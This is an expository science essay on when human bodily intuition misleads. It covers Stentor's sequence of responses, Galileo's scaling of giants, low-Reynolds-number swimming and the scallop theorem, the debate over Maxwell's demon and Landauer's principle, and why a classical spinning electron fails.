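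The evidence for this comes from snap judgements about race, which are very different from a scientist's decision about how to interpret a year's data, and Dacey says the proposal needs testing. Still, a checklist takes little effort and would have been useful in the cases above. Researchers could have written down both "Does the questioner know the answer?" and "Would the animal do this if nobody else were there?" beforehand.

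### A cell that changed its response

When researchers wrongly deny that an animal has some ability, the mistake usually leaves no evidence, because nobody runs the experiments that would have revealed the ability. *Stentor roeselii* is an unusual case in which we can see roughly what was lost because of the denial. It is a single cell, shaped like a trumpet and just large enough to see without a microscope. It anchors itself to something in a pond and uses beating hairs, called cilia, to draw food into its mouth.

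In a 1906 book, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described directing a stream of irritating carmine powder at a Stentor, a single-celled organism. The cell first bent away. If the powder kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, which pushed the particles off. Next it contracted into its tube, waited, and stretched out again. After contracting several times, it broke loose and swam away. Jennings pointed out that the powder had stayed the same while the response had changed, so something inside the cell must have changed.

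This behavior is easy to describe in human terms, as someone trying one mild remedy after another before giving up. Jennings was careful about such language, but he remarked that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, people would attribute hunger and desire to it on the same grounds as they do to dogs. A rival explanation was that simple organisms have fixed reflexes, in which one stimulus produces one response.

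In 1967 two researchers reported that they had tried to repeat Jennings's experiment and had not found the sequence. They had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which spends more of its time swimming freely. An animal that readily swims away when disturbed gives little chance to see what an anchored one would do first, so the failure, though good evidence about *Stentor coeruleus*, was poor evidence about Jennings's claim. Many biologists nevertheless took it to settle the matter.

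In 2019, Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena published a repeat of the experiment with the right species. They filmed the cells and used tiny plastic beads because carmine powder did not work well. Individual cells varied a great deal, and many skipped a step, but together they showed the order that Jennings had reported. Bending and reversing the cilia tended to come before contracting, and contracting came before letting go. One stimulus produced several responses in a regular order, which a fixed reflex does not explain.

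The human description also fit imperfectly, because nothing in the results suggests that the cells were getting fed up. Someone who is losing patience becomes more likely to leave with each new annoyance, but a cell that had just contracted was about equally likely to contract again or let go, however many times it had already contracted. On those odds, about half the cells would let go after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

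Jennings was therefore right about the behaviour, and for about fifty years most biologists had no reason to ask how a cell without a nervous system produces it. The coin toss went unnoticed for even longer, because finding it required taking the behaviour seriously enough to film it and count the responses.

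## Checking bodily intuition when size changes

Jennings's remark about an amoeba as large as a dog was about its mind, but enlarging an animal that much would also change the forces on its body. Physicists know how most forces grow with size and speed, so people can often work out before doing any experiment whether their bodily intuitions apply to something much larger or smaller.

One way to check bodily intuition is to divide one of two competing effects by the other. The units cancel, leaving what physicists call a dimensionless number. When it is far above 1, the first effect dominates, and when it is far below 1, the second does. A regime is a range of size, speed, energy or number in which the same effects dominate. Bodily intuition is a fair guide within the regime where a person acquired it. For very fast things, for instance, the relevant number is their speed divided by the speed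 of light. This ratio is tiny for everything people handle.

### Giants and whales

Galileo wrote *Two New Sciences* (1638) as a conversation among three men. One of them, Sagredo, argues that a large machine should be as strong as a small one with the same proportions, because mechanics rests on geometry and a large triangle has the same properties as a small one. Salviati, who usually speaks for Galileo, tells him that the larger machine is weaker.

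A person ten times taller than normal, with the same proportions, would also be ten times broader and deeper, and so would weigh 1,000 times as much. The strength of a leg bone depends on the area of its cross-section, which would be only 100 times larger. Each square centimetre of bone would therefore carry ten times the load. This is an example of the square–cube law, under which enlarging a body k times multiplies its areas by k², its weight by k³ and the stress on its bones by k.

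Galileo mostly worked with beams that stick out of a wall and bend under their own weight, but the result is the same. He showed that among beams of the same material and shape, only one size can just barely support itself. Larger beams break, and smaller ones can carry an extra load. In modern terms, the limiting beam is the one for which the ratio of the stress caused by its own weight to the stress that would break it equals 1.

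A giant could still stand if it had a different build. Galileo drew a bone three times as long as a normal one and thick enough to do the same job in a proportionally larger animal, and it looks extremely stout. If the animal weighs 27 times as much, the bone needs 27 times the cross-sectional area, which makes it about 5.2 times as thick rather than three times. *Galileo Among the Giants* (2023) connects the drawing with discussions at the Academy of the Lynx, a scientific society Galileo belonged to, about giant fossil bones.

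Simplicio, the third speaker, objects that whales are far larger than elephants and manage well. Salviati answers that water holds up a whale's body, so its bones don't have to. Sagredo adds that a whale pulled ashore would probably be crushed before long. Size alone does not break a skeleton, so someone who had memorised "large animals collapse" without the ratio behind it would have been wrong about whales.

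Galileo seems to have shared Sagredo's opinion at first. Peterson, in *Galileo's Discovery of Scaling Laws*, describes two lectures that the young Galileo gave on the layout of Hell in Dante's *Inferno*. One plan covered Hell with a roof about 400 miles thick, and Galileo had to answer the objection that it would fall in. He replied that a vault 30 *braccia* wide (a man is about three *braccia* tall) stands up well if it is four *braccia* thick, and would stand even if it were one. Peterson estimates that the same vault, enlarged to cover Hell, would be about 100,000 times weaker for its weight. He thinks that Galileo soon noticed the mistake and developed his theory of scaling because of it. The evidence for this is indirect, but Sagredo does say that his "brain already reels" when Salviati corrects him.

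### Falling mice and wet flies

Falls are less dangerous for small animals than for large ones. In *On Being the Right Size* (1926), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane claimed that a mouse could fall down a thousand-yard mine shaft and walk away if the ground was fairly soft, but that the same fall would kill a rat and do even more damage to a man or a horse.

An animal a tenth as long as another of the same shape has a thousandth of the weight but a hundredth of the surface. At any speed, air resistance is therefore ten times greater in proportion to its weight. A falling animal stops speeding up when air resistance equals its weight. Since this resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed, the smaller animal's top speed is about a third of the larger one's. Galileo noticed that a cat survives falls that would break a horse's bones, but he put this down to small bodies being stronger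 for their size, which helps the cat in addition to its lower top speed.

Water is much more dangerous to small animals than to large ones. Haldane estimated that a man getting out of the bath carries a film of water a fiftieth of an inch thick, which weighs about a pound. A wet mouse carries about its own weight in water, and a wet fly many times its own weight. If the film's thickness stays the same, an animal a tenth as long carries ten times as much water relative to its body weight. Surface tension is likely to trap a wet insect until it drowns, which is why many insects drink through a long proboscis. A person imagining life as a fly would probably worry about falling off the ceiling and overlook the danger of drinking.

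### The Reynolds number

Anything that swims has to push water out of the way, which takes force because water has inertia. It also has to overcome viscosity, the internal friction of the water. The first force grows roughly as density × speed² × length², and the second as viscosity × speed × length. Dividing the first by the second gives the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = density × speed × length ÷ viscosity

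| Swimmer in water | Density (kg/m³) | Speed (m/s) | Length (m) | Viscosity (Pa·s) | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Bacterium | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

Published Reynolds numbers vary because people choose different lengths and speeds and round the results. The physicist Edward Purcell (1977), in *Life at Low Reynolds Number*, gave about 10,000 for a man, 100 for a guppy, and 0.0001 or 0.00001 for microbes. Lauga (2010), in *Life around the scallop theorem*, gives about 0.0001 for the bacterium *E. coli* and 0.01 for human sperm. These differences don't affect the conclusion. On Purcell's figures, the number for a man is at least a hundred million times the number for a microbe, and the two are on opposite sides of 1.

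A human swimmer who stops kicking glides on for a while. Purcell calculated that a bacterium moving at 30 micrometres a second would stop in about 0.6 microseconds, after coasting about 0.1 angstrom, which is roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. (Random jostling by water molecules would move it further than that in the same time.)

One can check this by treating the bacterium as a sphere of radius *a*, with the same density as water. Its mass is (4/3)π × density × *a*³, and the viscous drag on it is 6π × viscosity × *a* × speed. Dividing the mass by the drag per unit of speed gives a stopping time of about (2/9) × density × *a*² ÷ viscosity. For a radius of one micrometre, this comes to 0.2 microseconds, and the sphere coasts about 0.07 angstrom, close to Purcell's figures. The coasting distance, as a fraction of the radius, is two-ninths of the Reynolds number. A bacterium's motion therefore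 depends almost entirely on the forces acting on it at that moment.

To help people imagine this, Purcell described a man in a swimming pool full of molasses who cannot move any part of his body faster than a centimetre a minute. Purcell would count him as a swimmer at low Reynolds number if he moved a few metres in a couple of weeks. The model is still human-like, but Purcell changed the fluid and the speed so that the man's Reynolds number matched that of a human sperm.

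### Why a tiny scallop would get nowhere

A real scallop opens its shell slowly and shuts it fast, squirting out water. People row and swim in a similar way, with a hard stroke followed by a gentle recovery.

Suppose a hand sweeps a fixed distance through the water. At a high Reynolds number, drag grows roughly with the square of the hand's speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the force but halves the time it lasts, so the total push doubles. A fast stroke therefore pushes the swimmer forward more than a slow recovery along the same path pushes the swimmer back. At a low Reynolds number, drag is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed doubles the force and halves the time, so the total push stays the same, and the recovery exactly cancels the stroke at any speed.

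Purcell called a motion reciprocal if the swimmer returns to its first shape by going through the same shapes in reverse. According to his scallop theorem, a swimmer that moves this way at very low Reynolds number ends each cycle where it started. A scallop has only one hinge, so it can't move any other way. Its speed at any moment is the rate at which the hinge turns multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the hinge's angle. The distance it travels therefore depends only on the hinge's starting and final angles. If opening from 20 to 80 degrees moves the scallop back five micrometres, closing from 80 to 20 degrees moves it forward five.

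An animal with two hinges can raise its front part, raise its rear part, lower the front and then lower the rear, so that the second half of the stroke is not the first half in reverse. Purcell invented this swimmer on paper and did not know whether any animal like it existed. Berkovich Lahav, Wiezel and Or (2026), in *Optimal control of a swimming robot based on Purcell's microswimmer model*, built a version from three plates with a total length of about 35 centimetres. They ran it in silicone oil 60,000 times as viscous as water, and each stroke took about 30 seconds.

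The robot's Reynolds number was about 0.039, so it was in the same regime as a microbe despite its size. The same movements in water would have given a number of about 2,300. The robot swam, but at best each stroke moved it less than a third as far as Purcell's original model predicted, largely because of drag from the float that carried its motors. Beyond a certain point, larger strokes moved it less far, which few human swimmers would expect.

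### A tail that turns

*E. coli* swims by rotating thin helical tails called flagella. A thin wire meets more drag when it moves sideways than when it moves lengthways, up to about twice as much in theory and about 1.5 times as much in Purcell's own models. If someone drags a slanted wire sideways, the fluid pushes back at an angle, partly along the wire's length. Every part of a rotating helix is slanted like this. Around each full turn of the helix, the sideways forces cancel and the forces along the axis add up. The helix can keep turning in one direction, so it never has to reverse its stroke.

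For a long time, biologists did not think that bacteria rotated their tails. Purcell recalls that around 1951, nearly everyone was convinced that the tail waved, because a rotating tail would need a rotary joint where it met the body. When the physicist Geoffrey Taylor built a model bacterium driven by a rubber band, he covered its turning helix with a rubber tube fixed to the body, so that the tail would wave without spinning. Human limbs cannot spin freely on an axle, and familiarity with them may have helped lead biologists to overlook rotation, though Purcell does not say so.

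In the 1970s, Howard Berg argued from the available evidence that bacterial flagella must rotate. Michael Silverman and Melvin Simon then used mutant bacteria that had only the stump of a flagellum. When a stump stuck to a microscope slide, the whole bacterium spun round at a steady speed.

Purcell warned that intuitions about pushing water backwards are irrelevant to the helix. But he admitted that the helix does move in the direction they predict, so someone who checked only the direction would think the intuitions were correct.

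The picture could also mislead them about efficiency. Purcell estimated that only about one per cent of the work of turning the helix is useful. An efficiency that low would be hopeless for a person swimming across a lake, but a bacterium needs so little power to swim, about half a watt per kilogram, that doubling its efficiency would save only a small part of its energy.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

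The scallop theorem applies to a single swimmer making a reciprocal motion in still fluid, with no inertia and no outside forces. The fluid must also be Newtonian, meaning that its viscosity does not depend on how fast it flows and its response does not depend on earlier movements. Lauga points out that relaxing any of these conditions may offer a way around the theorem. For example, two scallops that flap out of step can move by using each other's currents, although neither could swim alone. *Geometric Propulsion of a Scallop with Control-Dependent Hydrodynamics* (2026) shows that random jostling is not enough for a scallop to get around the theorem.

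Many fluids in the body, including blood and saliva, are not Newtonian. Qiu, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Swimming by reciprocal motion at low Reynolds number*, made a "micro-scallop" less than a millimetre across, with two shells, one hinge and small magnets to close it. They put it in a fluid that becomes more viscous when something moves through it quickly. When the shells closed fast and opened slowly, the device moved forward at 5.2 micrometres a second, with a Reynolds number of at most 0.003. It did not move forward when opening and closing took equal time, or when it was in glycerol, which is Newtonian.

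In this fluid, a hard stroke and a gentle recovery work again, because the fast stroke thickens the fluid between the shells and so increases the resistance they push against. Hyaluronic acid gets thinner under fast movement, so the device had to open fast and close slowly to move forward. A person relying on the feel of swimming would have chosen the wrong stroke for hyaluronic acid, and would have chosen the right one for the first fluid only by luck.

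In *Scallop Theorem for Swimming in Anisotropic Fluids*, Rajabi, Caf and colleagues (2025) used a magnetic field to rotate spheres about a fiftieth of a millimetre across. The spheres only drifted at random in water, but they travelled steadily in a liquid crystal, a fluid whose long molecules line up with one another. When the field rocked the spheres back and forth instead, they still moved through the liquid crystal, but more than ten times slower.

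The spheres' Reynolds numbers were only about 0.00001, so inertia cannot explain this. The important quantity was the Ericksen number, which compares viscous forces with the elastic forces that keep the molecules aligned. In this liquid crystal it is about 300,000 times the Reynolds number, so it can exceed 1 even for a microscopic sphere. *Swimming formula in a linearly viscous fluid with anisotropic and odd viscosity* (2026) proves that the scallop theorem still holds when viscosity differs with direction, as long as the fluid's resistance stays proportional to the rate of flow. A preferred direction in the fluid would therefore not have been enough to make the rocking work.

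The swimmer's own inertia can also matter. Hubert and Trosman (2020), in *The Scallop Theorem and Swimming at the Mesoscale*, found that two connected beads can propel themselves if they coast for different lengths of time, even when the fluid's inertia is negligible. A Reynolds number calculated from the fluid alone would not account for this effect. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocal swimming in viscoelastic granular hydrogels*, tested a pair of plates flapping in a bed of soft, wet beads. The plates made lasting progress at 1 flap per second but not at 0.5 or 2.5, and they moved in the opposite direction to the same plates in hard plastic beads. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to inertia combined with the time the beads take to fill the gaps behind the plates.

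Robots can also swim without a stroke. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes machines 0.3 millimetres long that do not flex. They produce an electric field that moves ions in the surrounding liquid, and the ions drag water past the robot. At their top speed of one body length a second, their Reynolds number is about 0.1. The theorem does not apply to them because it is about swimming by changing shape.

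### Using the check

Before trusting a bodily intuition about something of a very different size, one can do the following:

1. Ask which effect the intuition relies on and which effect competes with it, and write the two as a ratio.
2. Compute the ratio for a human and for the thing under study.
3. If the two results fall on opposite sides of 1, drop whatever part of the intuition depends on the side one has left.

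Inertia is negligible for a bacterium, so it cannot glide between strokes or move forward overall by making one stroke faster than the other. The intuition that a swimmer moves by pushing on the water still holds, because forces come in pairs at any size.

The third step is safest when both numbers are far from 1. Fu, Li and Ding (2026), in *From Propulsion to Suction*, put a toy submarine with a five-millimetre propeller in silicone oils of different thickness. They ran the propeller in the direction that drives the submarine forward in water. The submarine went forward at Reynolds numbers above about 175 and, slowly, below about 1.3, but it went backward between about 1.3 and 150. A spinning propeller flings fluid outwards, which lowers the pressure around it and sucks the hull back. In the middle range, this suction was stronger than the weakened jet behind the propeller. Someone who had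 tested only thin and very thick oils would reasonably have expected forward motion in between.

The check also depends on choosing the right ratio, as the liquid crystal shows, and people can only compare effects they have thought of. Purcell's man in molasses has the same Reynolds number as a sperm cell, so imagining how he swims is a good way to learn what a sperm cell's strokes can achieve. But he is far too heavy for molecules to knock him off course, so he would never discover from experience that this happens to smaller swimmers.

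## Checking the picture among molecules and electrons

The molecules that knock a small swimmer off course also prevent Maxwell's demon, the best-known tiny person in physics, from working. James Clerk Maxwell invented it in a letter of December 1867 to Peter Guthrie Tait, who was preparing a book on thermodynamics, and described it as a "very observant and neat-fingered being" that could see single molecules. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, named it a demon, although Maxwell did not approve of the name, according to *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020).

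### What Maxwell wanted the demon for

Heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and moving it the other way takes work, which is why a refrigerator needs electricity. This is one form of the second law of thermodynamics. Another form rules out an engine that does nothing except turn heat from its surroundings into work. A third is that the entropy of an isolated system should never fall. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of molecules fit what one can observe.

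Maxwell imagined a gas in a vessel with a wall across the middle. Side A is hotter than side B, so its molecules have more energy on average, but each side contains both fast and slow ones. The demon guards a hole in the wall, using a slide that has no mass and so takes no work to move. The demon lets a molecule out of A only if its energy is below the average in B, and out of B only if its energy is above the average in A.

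Suppose A holds three molecules with energies of 2, 4 and 6 units, and B holds three with energies of 1, 3 and 5. The averages are 4 and 3. The demon lets the molecule with 2 units into B and the one with 5 units into A, so A now averages 5 and B averages 2. The hot side has become hotter and the cold side colder, although the total energy is still 21 units and nobody has done any work. An engine could then run on the difference in temperature.

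Maxwell imagined the demon to question the second law, not to design such an engine. *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022) recounts that he told Tait he wanted "to pick a hole" in the law, and later wrote that the demon's purpose was to show that the law has only "a statistical certainty". *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1998), a history and critique of the demon, quotes his comparison with throwing a tumbler of water into the sea. Nobody will ever get the same tumblerful out again, although no law of mechanics forbids it.

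The demon made this point well because it differs from a person in only a few respects. It is small, quick and sharp-eyed, and it can do what people cannot. In 1878 Maxwell concluded that the idea of wasted energy "depends on the extent of our knowledge". A being that could follow and catch every molecule would not think of any energy as wasted. (Max Planck later wanted to rid physics of this sort of reference to human powers.)

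Maxwell's argument did not need a mind, and he seems to have known it. He remarked that a less intelligent demon, which let molecules through in only one direction, would be no more than a valve. Josef Loschmidt made the same argument in 1869 with an unspecified device in front of the hole instead of a demon.

### A door as small as what it sorts

By the early twentieth century, physicists could see the second law fail on a small scale without imagining a demon. In Brownian motion, specks in water seen under a microscope jiggle endlessly because molecules strike them unevenly. Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1904 that this visibly turns heat into movement. In 1888 Louis Georges Gouy had imagined tying a thread to such specks and using it to turn a ratchet wheel. If the device worked, tiny, temporary breaches of the law would add up to a steady supply of work.

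Marian Smoluchowski explained in 1912 why devices like this fail. One of his examples was a hole with a small flap, held shut by a weak spring, that should let particles through in only one direction. The flap doesn't stay shut, because anything warm jiggles, and lighter things jiggle faster. At room temperature, a 20-kilogram door jiggles at about a hundredth of a nanometre a second, while a flap with a hundred times the mass of a nitrogen molecule would jiggle at about 30 metres a second. Someone who pictures a doorkeeper will miss this and assume that the door stays shut until somebody opens it.

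A single molecule can push the flap open only if the spring yields to an energy of about kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the typical energy of thermal motion. The flap itself has about that much energy, so it keeps swinging open and letting molecules back through.

A stiffer spring does not help. Suppose that opening the flap takes 10 kT. The flap will have that much energy only about one 22,000th of the time, but only about the same fraction of the molecules that hit it will be able to push it open. What matters is the ratio of the opening energy to kT, and raising it reduces the flow of molecules equally in both directions. A flap much colder than the gas would work for a while, but only as an ordinary heat engine driven by the temperature difference between the gas and the flap.

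Smoluchowski concluded that no automatic device could keep producing work from heat at a single temperature, even if it occasionally succeeded by luck. He was less sure about a device with an intelligent operator. In the discussion after his 1912 lecture, the physicist Kaufmann suggested that such an operator's success might prove that physics and chemistry do not fully explain life. Smoluchowski replied that intelligence "extends beyond the boundaries of physics", though he thought that using it might well require energy. Doubts about whether the laws of physics applied arose only when the device was imagined with an intelligent operator instead of an automatic flap.

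### The cost of knowing and the cost of forgetting

Leo Szilard removed this doubt in 1929 by assuming that the operator, too, obeys the second law. He then looked for the point at which the operator pays. To make the problem as simple as possible, he reduced the gas to a single molecule in a cylinder, with surroundings that keep it at a constant temperature. His engine works like this:

1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, trapping the molecule in one half.
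2. The operator finds out which half it is in.
3. The partition now acts as a piston. The molecule pushes it to the far end, and the operator has attached a weight on the correct side, so the weight rises.
4. The operator takes the partition out, and the cycle can start again.

The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT divided by its volume, so the gas does kT ln 2 of work, or about 0.69 kT, as its volume doubles. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to lift a nitrogen molecule about six kilometres. All of this energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, which the second law forbids.

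Szilard concluded that finding the molecule must create enough entropy, on average, to offset the decrease. In 1951, Léon Brillouin gave the example of a demon in a dark vessel. The demon cannot see a molecule by the faint glow of the surroundings, because that glow looks the same in every direction. It needs a torch brighter than that glow, and the torch creates more entropy than the sorting removes.

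Rolf Landauer, who worked on computers at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must give off heat. If a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, resetting it to 0 without checking its value first reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

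Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied this to the demon in 1982. He argued that a sufficiently careful measurement can in principle dissipate no energy. But the demon has to record which side the molecule is on, and that record remains when the piston reaches the end. The demon has to erase it before the engine is fully back in its starting state.

| Step in one cycle | Szilard's account | Bennett's account |
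|---|---|---|
| Insert the partition | Free | Free |
| Find the molecule | Costs at least kT ln 2 on average | Free in principle |
| Let the molecule push the piston | Gains at most kT ln 2 | Gains at most kT ln 2 |
| Clear the memory | Not counted | Costs at least kT ln 2 |
| Total gain | Zero at best | Zero at best |

Each account was based on the entropy produced by something a person would have to do in the demon's place. Landauer's principle, however, came from research on how much energy computers need, and Bennett saw that it applied to the demon.

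### Two experiments with beads

After decades of arguments about imaginary machines, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built a real one, described in *Information heat engine* (2010). They joined two plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, and fixed the pair to a glass surface at one point so that it could rotate. Collisions with water molecules turned it at random. An electric field made some angles easier to hold than others, so the pair rotated as if on a spiral staircase, climbing in one direction and descending in the other.

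Left alone, the beads would go down on average. A camera measured their angle every 44 milliseconds. A computer switched the field only if the beads had happened to move up into a certain region, so that they would settle on the next step up. The beads climbed the staircase when the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds. When it was slow, they had already slipped back by the time the field changed, and they went down.

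With the fastest reaction, the beads were in the right region in about one measurement in 17. On average, they gained 0.062 kT more per cycle than the switching had put in. The information from each measurement was worth at most 0.22 kT in theory, and the machine converted about 28 per cent of that. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports 98.5 per cent for a later experiment with a single particle in a laser trap. Physicists have since moved on to quantum systems, as in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026).

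None of this breaks the second law. Toyabe's demon was a camera and some computers, which used far more energy than the beads gained. The experiment shows that information about a small system can be converted into work at a definite rate, but it does not show which step in the demon's handling of the information must use energy.

A French experiment, first published in 2012, measured the heat released by erasing one bit of information. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. The memory was a glass bead in water, two micrometres across. A laser switched rapidly between two spots about a micrometre apart, giving the bead two places to sit, the left for 0 and the right for 1. With the laser at full strength, the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop from one to the other by chance.

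To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until the bead could hop within about ten seconds. They then moved the water-filled cell so that the water dragged the bead to the left, and brightened the laser again. The procedure was the same wherever the bead had started. They calculated from the bead's path how much heat it had passed to the water, and averaged this over a few hundred repetitions.

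Slow erasures gave off less heat than fast ones. The results fitted a curve that would fall to 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to Landauer's minimum of 0.693 kT. By the same fit, an erasure with five seconds of pushing would give off more than three times the minimum. The minimum applies only to the average heat. In some single runs the bead gave off less than that, or even took in heat, because random collisions happened to push it the right way.

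The bead ended up in the wrong place at least one time in 20, partly because it could escape while the laser was brightening. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) attributes this incomplete erasure to the researchers' limited control over the shape of the trap. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum heat, so the researchers averaged only the runs in which the bead was on the left when the pushing stopped. They did not measure the heat from dimming and brightening the laser, but they simulated it and judged it small.

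Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, gained more control by tracking a particle and pushing it with electric forces, so that it behaved as though it were in a trap of whatever shape they chose. They too confirmed the limit. When they moved the particle in similar ways without reducing the number of possible states, there was no such minimum amount of work. This comparison ties the minimum to the loss of a possibility and not just to moving a particle.

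### Did the little person mislead physicists?

In the second part of *Exorcist XIV*, Earman and Norton (1999) accept that demons fail but think that most of the literature explains the failure badly. Norton, the philosopher who doubts that any general rule will sort good analogies from bad, objects here to one particular analogy. He and Earman write that the "anthropomorphising of the Demon is a mistake" and that it runs throughout the literature.

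Earman and Norton's main argument is a dilemma. If the demon and the gas together obey the second law, the demon cannot reduce their total entropy, whatever it knows or forgets, and talk of information adds nothing to the explanation. If they need not obey it, a rule such as "erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat" could save the law only if somebody justified that rule independently, but Landauer derived it by applying the second law to the memory. Earman and Norton call the first kind of explanation sound and the second profound, and deny that any information-based explanation of the demon's failure has been both.

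Their examples show how picturing a person can mislead. Smoluchowski's flap has no memory to clear, and its own jiggling explains why it fails, whether or not one says it "measures" each molecule that hits it. Other physicists have described force fields that would sort molecules by speed if the laws of nature allowed them. A rule about information doesn't apply to such a field, because no part of it gathers information. One writer argued that quantum mechanics defeats the demon because the demon has to tell identical particles apart. Earman and Norton reply that this seems natural only if one imagines "a tiny little man nervously scanning for molecules".

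They also accuse Bennett of treating two parts of the same demon differently. His argument that erasing the memory dissipates heat assumes that the memory jiggles like anything else at its temperature. But one of the devices he says can measure without dissipating heat uses a delicately balanced keel, which the molecule tips to one side. A keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly on its own, just as Smoluchowski's flap does.

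A molecular process can always run backwards by chance. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, calculates that making it 20 times as likely to finish as to slip back requires creating entropy of k ln 20, or about 3k. This is more than four times Landauer's minimum, and it applies to every step, whether or not the step erases anything. If Norton is right, measurement at this scale always creates entropy, and Szilard and Brillouin were closer to the truth about this than Bennett was.

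The bead experiments do not settle this. Both sides expect an ordinary memory to obey the second law, so both can accept that slow erasure gives off about 0.7 kT of heat. Bérut and colleagues counted only the heat that the bead passed to the water, not the energy that the laser and moving stage used to control the procedure. Testing Norton's claim would require measuring the entropy created by a whole molecular-sized device.

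Norton also objects to mixing up two kinds of probability. A molecule that can wander between two halves of a box spends time in both, but a memory that holds a 0 stays at 0, so a probability of 0.9 that it holds a 0 describes only what somebody knows about it. If the two states take up equal room, then on Norton's calculation, erasing the memory with a fixed procedure creates at least k ln 2 of entropy on average. Landauer's formula with a probability of 0.9 gives less than half as much. In Norton's view, the formula calculates heat from a person's uncertainty, which works only when the two kinds of probability happen to agree.

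Earman and Norton's other attempt to get around Bennett's argument is less convincing. They describe a computerised demon that runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each program is written for one memory state, so it can return the memory to its starting state without erasing it blindly. But the computer ends up in the same state whichever program it ran, so it has still turned two possible states into one, which is what Landauer meant by erasure.

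In his 2003 reply to the dilemma, Bennett granted that Landauer's principle follows from the second law, but said it is still useful for teaching because it corrects the belief that every operation on information dissipates about kT of energy. Norton rejects this defence because he thinks the belief is roughly true. *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* simply calls Earman and Norton mistaken, and repeats that destroying information unavoidably increases entropy, while acquiring it need not.

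*Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) offers a better reply to the charge of circularity. On its view, Bennett's argument is useful because it replaces a hard problem with an easy one. Nobody can work out the mechanics of every conceivable demon. But if Bennett is right, a demon can break the second law only if erasing one bit of its memory can, whether that memory is made of silicon or neurons. Erasing a bit is simple enough to analyse with ordinary mechanics, without assuming the second law. This reply works for demons that keep records, but it doesn't answer the complaint that many demons keep none.

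In *Too Good to Be True*, Norton says the long debate "distracted us", himself included, from asking directly whether a demon is possible. He thinks a short argument shows it is not. A working demon would have to take a gas from almost any of its usual states to one of a much smaller set of unusual ones. But under the ordinary laws of mechanics, different starting states never merge, and by Liouville's theorem, which has a quantum version, a set of states keeps the same total volume however its shape changes. A large set therefore cannot fit into a small one. The argument applies equally to flaps, ratchets and computers, and doesn't involve knowledge or memory.

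That is a strong case that the person was never needed to explain why the demon fails, but a weaker case against having imagined one. Maxwell used the demon to make a correct point about the second law, and Szilard's operator led to a rate of exchange between information and work that Toyabe and colleagues later tested. The trouble came from treating the demon's seeing and remembering as the explanation, when only one kind of demon does either. Norton (2015), in *Maxwell's Demon Does Not Compute*, allows that modelling a physical process as information processing is sometimes very instructive, but says that each case needs its own test. The argument continues, and *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) still lists the demon's compatibility with fundamental physics among its main questions.

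### An electron that spins like a ball

We picture Maxwell's demon with a person's eyes and hands. Our picture of a spinning electron also draws, less obviously, on our experience of handling solid objects that have a surface and turn at some speed.

In the early 1920s, physicists could not explain why many spectral lines split as they did, particularly in a magnetic field. In December 1924 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that the electron has an extra property with two possible values, and insisted that no classical picture could describe it. Ralph Kronig, and then George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit in 1925, suggested that the electron was rotating, which *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"* (2007) describes as a less radical step.

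A rotating charge acts as a magnet. If an electron is a magnet that can point either along or against a magnetic field, it can have two slightly different energies, and a single spectral line can split into two. An electron moving round a nucleus experiences a magnetic field even when none is applied, which explains close pairs such as the two yellow lines of sodium. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit assigned the electron an angular momentum of ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of momentum, depends on the turning mass, its distance from the axis and its speed.

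If the electron is a ball, one can work out how fast its surface moves. For a solid ball of mass *m* and radius *r* whose equator moves at speed *v*, the angular momentum is (2/5)*mrv*. Setting this equal to ħ/2 gives

*v* = 5ħ ÷ (4*mr*)

The electron's mass is 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms and ħ is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For the radius, physicists used the "classical" value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, at which the energy of the electron's electric field would account for roughly all of its mass. The speed is then about 5.1 × 10¹⁰ metres a second, or 170 times the speed of light.

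Even if all the electron's mass lay in a ring round its equator, the ring would still have to move at nearly 70 times the speed of light. A larger electron could turn more slowly, but *How Electrons Spin* (2018) calculates that it would need a radius of roughly 10⁻¹¹ centimetres, about a hundred times the classical one, to stay below the speed of light. Collision experiments have found no sign that the electron has any size, down to distances far smaller than either radius. Batra and Hübsch (2012), in *On the Mirage of the Classical Electron of Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit*, add that a spinning ball of charge would fly apart in about 10⁻³¹ seconds.

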